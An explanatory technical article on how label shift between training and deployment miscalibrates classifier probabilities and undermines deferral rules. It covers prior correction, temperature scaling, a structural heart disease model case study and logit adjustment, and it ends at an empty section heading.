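# How label skew between training and test data distorts class probabilities and breaks deferral

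## Class probabilities, deferral and the ways labels can differ

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" or "no disease" for a scan, or "fraud" or "legitimate" for a payment. It learns to do this from labeled examples, and most classifiers also give a probability for each class, based on those examples. If the mix of classes changes once the classifier is in use, or if people assign the labels differently, the probabilities no longer match how often each class occurs. Any procedure that relies on them then goes wrong, including the common practice of deferral, in which the classifier decides the cases where its probability for one class is high and a person decides the rest.

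Suppose a clinic screens patients for a disease using a classifier trained on scans of which half were positive (from patients with the disease) and half negative. On such data its probabilities were exactly right, so 80 in 100 scans that scored 80% for disease were positive. The classifier decides alone when it gives either class more than 80%, and a radiologist reads every other scan. In the clinic only one patient in twenty has the disease, so about 17 in 100 scans that score 80% for disease are positive. A scan that scores 90% gets a positive diagnosis without a radiologist, and that diagnosis is wrong about two times in three. A scan that scores 50% goes to the radiologist as if it were equally likely to be positive or negative, although only one such scan in twenty is positive.

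### Probability, confidence and calibration

Here x is an input and y is its label. The training distribution p(x, y) gives how often each input occurs with each label in the training data, and the test distribution q(x, y) gives the same for the data the model is used on. The *class prior* p(y) is the share of each class before looking at an input. It is also called the base rate or, in medicine, prevalence. For the clinic's disease it is 50% in training and 5% in use. The *class probability* p(y|x) is the probability of a class given a particular input, and the classifier estimates it. *Confidence* is the largest class probability for an input, so if a scan has a 10% probability of disease, the classifier's confidence in the negative answer is 90%.

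A classifier is *calibrated* when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) gives the usual example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A calibrated classifier may still be unable to tell the classes apart. If 5% of the clinic's patients have the disease, a classifier that gives every patient a 5% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

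Calibration also depends on both the model and the data distribution. Guo and colleagues define it using probabilities over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the same classifier can be calibrated on the training distribution and miscalibrated on the test distribution. Their paper studied a different problem. They found that image networks in 2017 were overconfident even on test data from the training distribution, and linked this to larger networks and weaker regularisation (the techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

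A *reliability diagram* shows how well a model is calibrated. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on six cases and gets three right, and a confidence of 0.7 on four others and gets three right. The six-case bin has an accuracy of 0.5, far below the diagonal, and the four-case bin has an accuracy of 0.75, just above it. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents.

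*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, each weighted by its bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

For the ten cases that is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. If all ten are put in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.82, the accuracy is 0.6 and the ECE falls to 0.22, though no prediction has changed. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) treats ECE as a diagnostic for comparing models and warns that it depends heavily on the bins. Most papers still report ECE, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), and Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, suggests that it may persist simply because it is easy and intuitive.

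With skewed classes, ECE has a worse weakness than its bins, because it uses only the probability of the top class. A cruder classifier for the clinic might score every scan at either 90% or 10% for disease and be right on 90% of scans from both sick and healthy patients. It is calibrated on the balanced training data. Among 1,000 clinic patients, 50 are sick, of whom 45 score 90%, and 950 are healthy, of whom 95 score 90%. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 for all 1,000 patients and it is right about 900 of them, so the ECE is exactly zero. But only 45 of the 140 patients with a 90% score, or 32%, have the disease. The overconfidence on positive answers and the underconfidence on negative ones cancel because they fall in the same bin. *Class-wise ECE*, which *RCProb* (2026) uses as a check alongside ordinary ECE, bins the probabilities of each class separately, compares them with how often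 that class occurs in each bin, and averages over the classes. For this classifier it is 0.16.

### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The joint distribution p(x, y) equals p(y) p(x|y), which describes drawing a class and then an input from that class. It also equals p(x) p(y|x), which describes drawing an input and then a label for it. Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes while the other stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes four basic types with medical examples.

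| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The class priors | The inputs within each class | A disease is commoner at one hospital than at another, with the same symptoms |
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The class probabilities given the input | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Concept shift | The class probabilities given the input | The inputs | A revised treatment protocol changes the outcome for similar patients |
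| Anti-causal feature shift | The inputs within each class | The class priors | New imaging equipment gives a different picture of the same pathology |

Misdiagnosing the shift leads to the wrong repair. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the data, a standard correction, and gain little. Then they notice that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. They needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

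Label shift is the natural assumption when the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms or an object produces its image. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia predictor trained in August on the past year's chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. In January it labels 5% of a week's patients positive. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, so p(x|y) has not changed, but p(y) has risen because more people are sick. Lipton et al. reason that the true share is probably above 5%, because a model with such a low prior will underestimate pneumonia when the image is ambiguous.

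Covariate shift is the more natural assumption when the input causes the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), whether p(x) or p(y) is considered to have changed depends mostly on the causal direction one assumes.

Under label shift, p(y|x) changes too. During an outbreak, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia than it was before, even though pneumonia causes the same cough. Papers therefore describe the same problem as a change in either p(y) or p(y|x). Lipton and colleagues use p(y). *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists "label skew" among the shifts in p(y|x), though its experiment changes the class priors by training on ten times as many images of some classes as of others and testing on equal numbers. Both descriptions are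 correct unless every input has only one possible label. In that case p(y|x) is 0 or 1 and doesn't change with the mix of classes.

Concept shift and label shift both change p(y|x), but label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so a short formula can correct every probability once the new class priors are known. No such formula exists when the boundary between the classes has moved, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that the model then needs a further phase of learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

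Terminology varies across fields. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and prevalence shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which most others call concept shift. *Label skew* is the loosest of these terms. It covers any difference in labels between training and test data, but most often refers to a training set in which some classes have too many or too few examples.

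The four types of shift usually occur in combination. Butler and colleagues judge that combined shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for many ordinary tasks.

### When to defer

A *deferral rule* decides, case by case, whether the classifier answers or passes the case on. The classic one is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give its two-class form. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and deferring costs c, which is less than 0.5. Write p(+|x) for the probability that the input is positive. Answering "positive" then costs 1 − p(+|x) on average, answering "negative" costs p(+|x), and deferring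 costs c whatever the input. Picking the cheapest option gives the rule:

- answer "positive" if p(+|x) is above 1 − c;
- answer "negative" if p(+|x) is below c;
- defer if p(+|x) lies between c and 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which is the clinic's rule. The value of c is capped at 0.5 because, with two classes, the better answer never has an expected cost above 0.5, so deferring at a higher cost would never be the better choice. With more classes, the rule defers whenever the confidence is 1 − c or lower.

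Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true class probabilities, but a real system has to use the model's estimates. Some error in these estimates is harmless. At c = 0.2, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since both exceed the threshold of 0.8. An error does harm when it moves a case across a threshold, as with the clinic's scan that scores 90% but has a true probability of 32%.

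The rule also covers only one of the two reasons for abstaining that *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. It handles ambiguity, as when positive and negative cases look alike, but not novelty, when an input is unlike anything in the training data. To catch novel inputs, a system needs some measure of how far they lie from that data.

The deferred case may go to another model. In a *cascade*, models run from cheapest to most expensive. The cascade returns a model's answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold; otherwise the input goes to the next model. The last model answers regardless of its confidence. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) describes cascades as the main way operators of large language models limit the cost of answering queries, and calls the calibration problem of confidence thresholds well documented. Much less is known about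 how well cascades work when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, a question that *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes as "largely unexplored".

A constant cost c leaves out the possibility that the person who receives a deferred case may also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace it with a cost that depends on the expert's decision. Their setting is *learning to defer*, which means training the classifier together with the component that hands cases over. Their examples are chest X-ray triage and content moderation, where an algorithm filters out the obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest. The expert may have information the model lacks, so the best choice in each case depends on which is more likely to be right. Experts also change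 their behaviour, but *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not analyse such shifts. It lists over-reliance on imperfect experts and uneven error rates across subgroups among the risks of any deferral system.

### Where label skew comes from

Label skew often starts with a rare class. Fraud, disease screening and credit default all supply far fewer positive cases than negative ones, and developers usually respond by resampling, as *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) notes. They duplicate rare examples, discard common ones, or generate artificial rare examples with a technique called SMOTE. Others leave the data alone and give mistakes on the rare class more weight in training, an option that *Tipping the Balance* (2026) lists beside resampling for models of clinical risk. A balanced training set like the clinic's differs from the patient population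 because someone deliberately resampled it. SMOTE also alters the inputs within the rare class, so the result is not pure label shift. Some data sets are balanced from the start. Lipton and colleagues observe that vision systems commonly learn from equal numbers of each class, a mix that real tasks rarely have.

Skew also appears when a model is moved to a new setting. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, name season, geography and the selection of samples as common causes in medical imaging. Developers seem to give this little attention. Of 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same medical data sets as their study, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating the model. Skew can arise even within a single health system, because hospital patients are typically sicker than those a general practitioner sees.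 Butler and colleagues warn that a model developed on hospital admissions may be miscalibrated in primary care.

The remaining source is a change in how labels are assigned. When the clinical definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, the set of patients who counted as septic also changed. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome, and a model trained on those records learned labels that doctors no longer use for those cases. Smaller changes happen within ordinary projects. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses the term "annotation drift" for labels that change because the team has new annotators or a new procedure. It recommends a fixed method for converting old labels to the new standard, because a project without one could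 lose much of its data.

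## How a changed class prior distorts every probability

Label shift doesn't change the distribution of inputs within each class, so Bayes' rule can correct each predicted probability using only the old and new class priors. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives this correction using the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people however rare the disease is outside the study.

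### From Bayes' rule to the class weight

Write k for a class, p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Bayes' rule, solved for the inputs within a class, holds in both:

p(x|k) = p(k|x) p(x) ÷ p(k)

q(x|k) = q(k|x) q(x) ÷ q(k)

Under label shift p(x|k) and q(x|k) are equal, so the right-hand sides are equal too. Solving for the test probability gives

q(k|x) = [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × [q(k) ÷ p(k)] × p(k|x)

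The ratio q(k) ÷ p(k) is the *class weight* w(k), the test prior divided by the training prior. The ratio p(x) ÷ q(x) would be hard to estimate, since it compares how common one particular input is in two populations. But it is the same for every class, and the test probabilities have to sum to 1, so dividing by the total removes it:

q(k|x) = w(k) p(k|x) ÷ Σ w(j) p(j|x), summing over all classes j

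We can correct a model's probabilities by multiplying each one by its class weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the clinic, where the disease's prior fell from 50% to 5%, the weight is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 for "disease" and 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 for "no disease". A scan that scores 90% for disease gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "disease" and 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 for "no disease", so its corrected probability of disease is 0.09 ÷ 0.28, or about 32%.

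Elkan (2001) proved the two-class case in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* as a theorem about true probabilities, so it holds for any kind of classifier. A real model's estimates have to be right for the training distribution before the formula can make them right for another one. Label shift papers often repeat this condition, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers often don't meet it because they are overconfident.

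With two classes the formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the probability of a class divided by the probability of the other. The rescaling cancels, which leaves

test odds = training odds × w(+) ÷ w(−)

For the clinic, the correction multiplies every scan's odds by 0.1 ÷ 1.9, or 1/19. Dividing the prior odds in use, 1 to 19, by those in training, 1 to 1, gives the same number. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the correction as two multiplications of odds, one to cancel the training prior and one to apply the test prior. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so every scan's log-odds fall by the same amount, ln 19 or about 2.94.

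With more classes, the equivalent step is to add the logarithm of each class's weight to its *logit*, the raw score a network computes before converting scores into probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for image data sets with a few very common "head" classes and many rare "tail" classes. Suppose a head class supplies 10% of the training images and a tail class 0.01%, and the test set has 100 equally common classes. The weights are 0.1 and 100, so the correction multiplies the odds of the tail class against the head class by 1,000 for every image.

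### How large the error gets

A constant shift in log-odds produces very uneven errors in probability. This is the clinic's case, with the odds divided by 19:

| Stated probability of disease | Stated odds | True odds | True probability | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
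| 0.90 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 5.2 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 52.6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The overstatement is largest when the stated and true log-odds are equally far from zero on opposite sides. In this example, the stated probability there is 0.81 and the true one is 0.19. If the odds are wrong by a factor of r, the largest error in the probability is (√r − 1) ÷ (√r + 1), which is 0.63 when r is 19. The error can reach 0.17 even when r is 2, and raising the prior from 5% to 9.5% doubles the odds.

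The absolute error shrinks as probabilities approach 0 or 1, so label shift does little harm to a classifier that separates the classes almost perfectly and gives few probabilities in between. The error is largest for ambiguous cases, which are the ones a deferral rule has to sort. Relative error stays large near 0, where a stated 1% is about 19 times the true probability.

A model overstates the probability of a class that has become rarer since training and understates the probability of one that has become more common. For Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia predictor, a rise in the prior from 0.1% to 5% would multiply the odds of pneumonia by about 53, so when the model predicted 2%, the correct probability would be roughly 52%.

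The table also shows why the correction needs very accurate probabilities from the model. It spreads probabilities between 0.95 and 1 over the range from 0.5 to 1. Flores and colleagues point out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size when the prior changes, but the resulting error in probability may grow or shrink. If the model gives a scan 0.97 when the right probability on the training distribution is 0.95, the corrected probability is 0.63 instead of 0.50, so the error grows from two percentage points to thirteen.

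### What AUC and accuracy miss

Dividing all odds by 19 lowers every probability of disease but doesn't change how the scans rank, so any measure that depends only on the ranking stays the same. The best known is the area under the *ROC curve* (AUC). The curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

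Another reason label shift doesn't change the curve is that both shares are measured within a class, and label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within a class. The cruder classifier from the previous section, which scores every scan 90% or 10%, has an AUC of 0.90 both on the balanced training data and in the clinic, although only 32% of its positive answers in the clinic are correct.

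Its accuracy is also 90% in both places, although calling everybody healthy would be 95% accurate in the clinic. Saerens and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two artificial classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which one class made up anywhere from 10% to 90%. Averaged over ten runs, the uncorrected network's accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4% at every prior. At the 10% prior it was 90.1%, about the same as always choosing the common class, and correcting the probabilities with the true priors raised it to 94.0%. At priors between 40% and 60%, the correction gained almost nothing.

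Flores and colleagues give a general argument against both accuracy and AUC. Accuracy reduces each probability to a yes or no, which discards the information needed to check calibration, and it measures performance at only one class prior. They prove that, for a calibrated model, AUC is equivalent to an average of accuracy over many class priors, with the model's scores corrected for each prior. But the model's scores determine which priors enter the average, so two models trained on the same data may be averaged over different populations. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures how well a model would do if it were first perfectly calibrated.

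Flores and colleagues give the example of APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive-care patients, used to predict death in hospital. In the public part of the eICU database, the score had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But it was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. When Flores and colleagues compared the groups at equal death rates, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. They note that the sample is too small to support a general claim about the score. They propose a replacement measure that averages performance over the priors experts consider plausible and includes the costs of the two kinds of error.

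The ranking argument holds only for two classes. With three, the rescaling total differs from input to input, and the order can flip. Suppose classes A, B and C are equally common in training but make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the test data. One input has probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and another has 0.4 for A and 0.6 for C, so the first ranks higher by probability of A. After correction, the first input's probability of A is 0.33 and the second's is 0.67, so the second ranks higher.

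Two simpler measures do catch the problem. *Calibration-in-the-large* is the observed share of positive cases minus the average stated probability. For the cruder classifier in the clinic it is 5% − 21%, or −0.16. The *calibration slope* comes from fitting a line to the log-odds:

true log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

A slope b below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 0.5. If the model was calibrated in training, pure label shift leaves b at 1 and moves only the intercept a, to −2.94 for the clinic. A slope far from 1 is evidence that something besides the prior is wrong.

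### Why temperature scaling cannot repair it

*Temperature scaling* is probably the most popular recalibration method. It divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to make the probabilities best fit held-out training data. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by T, which changes the slope but leaves the intercept at zero. A predicted probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 for any T, although in the clinic it should become 0.05.

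No other value of T fixes this, because different scans need different temperatures. Turning a stated 0.1 into the correct 0.006 requires a T of 0.43, and turning 0.99 into 0.84 requires a T of 2.8. Turning 0.9 into 0.32 would require a negative T, which would reverse the ranking. A positive T also never moves a probability across 0.5, but the correct adjustment moves every probability between 0.5 and 0.95 below 0.5, which changes the more likely class for those scans.

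The remedy is to add a constant for each class. Godau and colleagues do this in their workflow for medical images because, they note, one parameter cannot correct for a mismatch in prevalence. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, call their version bias-corrected temperature scaling. For two classes it is the same as *Platt scaling*, an older method that fits both a and b. They found that the constants helped even without any shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A temperature-scaled model's average probability for each class did not match that class's share of new data from the same distribution, and adding the constants greatly reduced the mismatch.

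A constant alone is not always enough. According to *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026), the slope also needs fixing if the model was already miscalibrated on its training distribution. It makes sense to fit the slope and constants on held-out training data first, then add the logarithms of the class weights.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two chest X-ray networks on one dataset, CheXpert, and applied them to another, MIMIC-CXR. All the fitted temperatures were below 1 (0.75 to 0.82), which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. On MIMIC-CXR, the expected calibration error did not improve consistently, and confidence in wrong answers rose. Label shift may not be the only cause, because the two datasets differ in more than their class priors.

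### EchoNext-Mini at a second hospital

EchoNext-Mini is a publicly released model for detecting structural heart disease, abnormalities of the heart's valves, chambers or surrounding tissue. It takes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, along with the patient's age, sex and a few measurements. It returns twelve probabilities, eleven for particular conditions and one for having any of them. *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) describes the model's data, which are 100,000 ECGs recorded between 2008 and 2022 at Columbia University Irving Medical Center from adults who also had an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that supplies the diagnosis.

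*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested the model without retraining on 45,878 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each patient contributed one ECG, taken at most a year before an echocardiogram and typically two days before. The labels came from the echocardiogram's structured measurements. The study also tested the model on its own benchmark test set of 5,442 ECGs, partly to check whether any miscalibration came from the model or the new hospital.

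In MIMIC-IV, 47.2% of patients had some structural heart disease, and the prevalence of individual conditions ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%. The model still ranked patients fairly well. Its AUC for any disease was 0.790, against 0.820 on the benchmark, and its AUCs for five of the eleven conditions were within 0.010 of their benchmark values. The any-disease probabilities were also nearly calibrated, with an average of 44.4% and a calibration slope of 0.93. The average probabilities for the eleven individual conditions were all far too high, between 28% and 42% however rare the condition was. For pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), the average was 38.8%, though only 0.6% of patients had it.

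The eleven outputs were about as inflated on the benchmark as at the new hospital, so the hospital did not cause the problem. The model's last layer adds a constant to each output's log-odds. If the model's probabilities reflected prevalence, each constant would be near the log-odds of that condition's share of the training data. Otabor and colleagues found that all twelve are within 0.05 of zero, although the most common condition was more than sixty times as frequent in training as the rarest. Log-odds of zero correspond to a prior of 50%, so the outputs behave as if each condition were present in half of cases. This would also explain why the any-disease output was nearly right, since its true prior is close to 50%. Giving extra weight to rare positive cases in training would produce this pattern, but the study does not establish that this happened.

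The researchers corrected the probabilities with the closed-form shift, adding the log-odds of each condition's prevalence in the training data to the log-odds of its output. This changes the prior from 50% to that prevalence and requires no labels from the new hospital. On the benchmark, the mean absolute calibration-in-the-large over the twelve outputs fell from 0.251 to 0.014. On MIMIC-IV, the same average, calculated from the study's figures for each output, fell from 0.270 to 0.023. The slopes hardly moved, as expected when only the intercept changes. Nine of the twelve were identical to two decimals, and the largest change was 0.06.

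Otabor and colleagues compared this with Platt scaling fitted on MIMIC-IV's own labels, using five-fold cross-validation so that no patient's label influenced their own corrected probability. They scored both methods by *Brier skill*, which is based on the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect model scores 1, and giving every patient the observed prevalence scores 0. Before correction, all eleven conditions scored below 0, worse than that baseline.

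| Output | AUC | Observed prevalence | Average probability, as released | Average after prior shift | Brier skill, prior shift | Brier skill, local Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 0.790 | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Weak pumping of the left ventricle | 0.835 | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% | 0.202 | 0.235 |
| High pressure in the lung artery | 0.768 | 10.8% | 40.2% | 16.5% | 0.052 | 0.095 |
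| Right ventricular dysfunction | 0.837 | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 0.038 | 0.135 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.783 | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Pulmonic regurgitation | 0.723 | 1.6% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.765 | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% | −0.059 | 0.006 |

For most outputs, the prior shift did about as well as local recalibration. Right ventricular dysfunction had the highest AUC of the twelve outputs, but after the shift its average probability was still nearly twice the observed prevalence. Local recalibration more than tripled its Brier skill. Otabor and colleagues say that local recalibration did better where the hospital's prevalence was furthest from the training prevalence. This difference is a second label shift, which a correction based on training data doesn't remove. The training prevalence may also differ from the prevalence among patients,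 because the training data can include several ECGs from one person, as Elias and Finer note. If sicker people have more recordings, their conditions are overrepresented.

Calibration-in-the-large can make predictions for a rare condition look better than they are. For pulmonic regurgitation, a leaking valve, the error remaining after correction is only 0.010, but the corrected average probability is less than half the true rate. The calibration slope is 0.56, the lowest of the twelve, so the probabilities are also too extreme, and changing the prior cannot fix that.

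Pericardial effusion was the only condition for which the corrected probabilities did worse than assigning every patient the prevalence. The labels may partly explain this. Echocardiographers at the second hospital graded effusion in only a minority of studies, and Otabor and colleagues counted every blank as negative. When they kept only the graded studies, AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.680, so both the 0.6% prevalence and the error measured against it are uncertain.

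## What models learn from skewed or rebalanced training sets

Multiplying a model's probabilities by the class weights works only if those probabilities were right for the training distribution. Skewed data make that hard because the model trains on so few examples of the rare classes. ImageNet-LT (long-tailed), an image data set with 1,000 classes, has 1,280 training images for its most common class and 5 for its rarest. Five images show little of how a class varies, and a large network can memorise them. It then gives the right class a high probability on those five images, but may give it a low probability on new images of the same class.

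Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, describe how networks trained on long-tailed data generalise well on head classes, overfit tail classes, and are more overconfident about head classes on a balanced test set. The skew also hinders recalibration, because the held-out data that developers use to fit a temperature have the same skew. Chen and Su held out a fifth of their long-tailed CIFAR-10, and the same split would leave a class of five images with only one for calibration. A temperature fitted this way reduced the overconfidence on balanced test images but did not remove it.

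Their remedy summarises each class by the mean and spread of its images in the network's internal representation, then blends each tail class's statistics with those of the most similar head classes. The blended statistics determine how much weight each tail-class image gets when they fit the temperature. They report better calibration on four image data sets, but the method relies on the doubtful assumption that p(y|x) is the same in the long-tailed and the balanced data, although label shift changes it.

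### Minority-class probabilities behind a good average

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, argue that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of minority-class cases, even when overall calibration looks good. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 49 are sick:

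| Group | Patients | Sick | Share sick | Model's probability of disease | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 950 | 19 | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Warning signs | 50 | 30 | 60% | 41% | −19 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0 |

The average predicted probability equals the share of sick patients, so calibration-in-the-large is perfect. The ECE is also low, at 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019. But the predicted probabilities are off by 19 points for the fifty patients who matter most, and the model classifies all fifty as healthy although thirty are sick. This error barely affects the overall measures because these patients are only 5% of the total.

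Wallace and Dahabreh draw many balanced random samples of the data, calibrate an estimator on each, and average the estimators' probabilities. They report that this drastically improves the estimates for minority cases, such as sick patients, with little effect on overall calibration. However, calibrating on balanced samples fits the probabilities to a prior of 50%, which raises the probability of the minority class for every case. Higher probabilities for sick patients therefore don't prove that the estimates have improved.

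In *Towards understanding the bias in decision trees*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) make the broader objection that Wallace and Dahabreh relied largely on minority cases receiving small probabilities, which can be correct. In the table, a perfect model would give 19 of the sick patients a probability of 2% and the other 30 a probability of 60%, an average of 38%, while the flawed model's average is 26%. Only the 12 points between them are error, and the remaining distance to 100% reflects how hard the disease is to recognise. Phelps and colleagues describe a simulation of a million cases in which the outcome occurs in about 0.22% of cases and no case has a true probability above 6%, so even a perfect model would give every positive case a probability of 6% or less.

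Wallace and Dahabreh also pointed to a known bias in logistic regression, which underestimates the probability of rare events when the sample is small. Phelps and colleagues calculated that, in a sample of 500 cases with a prevalence of 2%, this bias lowers the log-odds by about 0.049, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.488. That is far too small to explain the low probabilities Wallace and Dahabreh saw. Underestimation like that in the table is possible, but detecting it requires comparing the probabilities with observed frequencies among similar cases, as the table does, because the average probability of the positive cases doesn't show it.

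The same objection applies to predicted classes. If no case has a true probability above 0.5 of belonging to the rare class, a perfect model with a threshold of 0.5 never predicts that class. Phelps and colleagues suspect this explains some older reports of models that "neglect" the minority class, and cite studies that got good results by lowering the threshold.

### Logit adjustment and the effective prior

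Researchers who study long-tailed image data usually train on skewed data and test on balanced data. All classes then have the same test prior, so adding its logarithm to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The prior correction therefore reduces to subtracting the logarithm of each class's training prior from its logit, a step known as *logit adjustment*.

Developers can correct for label skew after training or during it. To correct during training, they add the log class priors to the logits when computing the loss and leave them out at test time. Training fits the sum to the skewed data, so the logits alone learn to fit balanced data.

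Adjustment after training assumes that the network has learned p(y|x) accurately, which Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) call a strong assumption in *Prior2Posterior*. They compare the class frequencies with the network's *effective prior*, the average probability it gives each class over the training images. In a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest, the effective prior was higher than the class frequency for head classes and lower for the rest, so the network favoured head classes even more than the counts suggested.

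Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting and imperfect optimisation. If a network has a free constant for each class and training reaches the exact minimum of the usual cross-entropy loss, its effective prior must equal the class frequencies. If the two differ, training stopped short of that minimum or something else, such as regularisation, moved the network away from it.

Their correction uses the effective prior in place of the class frequency. Suppose a class supplies 10% of the training images, the network assigns it an average probability of 13%, and the test set has 100 equally common classes. The class weight is 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1 based on counts and 0.01 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.077, based on the effective prior. A correction based on counts would leave the class's odds about 1.3 times too high.

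Plain training on the skewed CIFAR-100 gave 43.4% accuracy on a balanced test set. Adjusting by class frequencies raised this to 48.7%, and adjusting by the effective prior raised it to 49.6%. When the largest class had only ten times as many images as the smallest, the three figures were 64.3%, 65.9% and 66.0%. In both cases, adjusting by class frequencies gave most of the gain.

The effective prior helps more with networks that already have the adjustment in their training loss. On ImageNet-LT, such a network still had a small bias towards head classes, though it should have needed no further correction. Removing that bias with the effective prior raised accuracy from 53.8% to 54.7%, whereas a second adjustment by class frequencies lowered it. On a skewed version of CIFAR-10, correcting with the effective prior raised accuracy from 80.8% to 85.8%.

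These gains in accuracy do not show that the probabilities became right. Bhat and colleagues call a correction optimal if the average corrected probability of each class equals its test prior. This requirement is weak, because a model that output the test prior for every image would also meet it.

### A low calibration error with useless predictions

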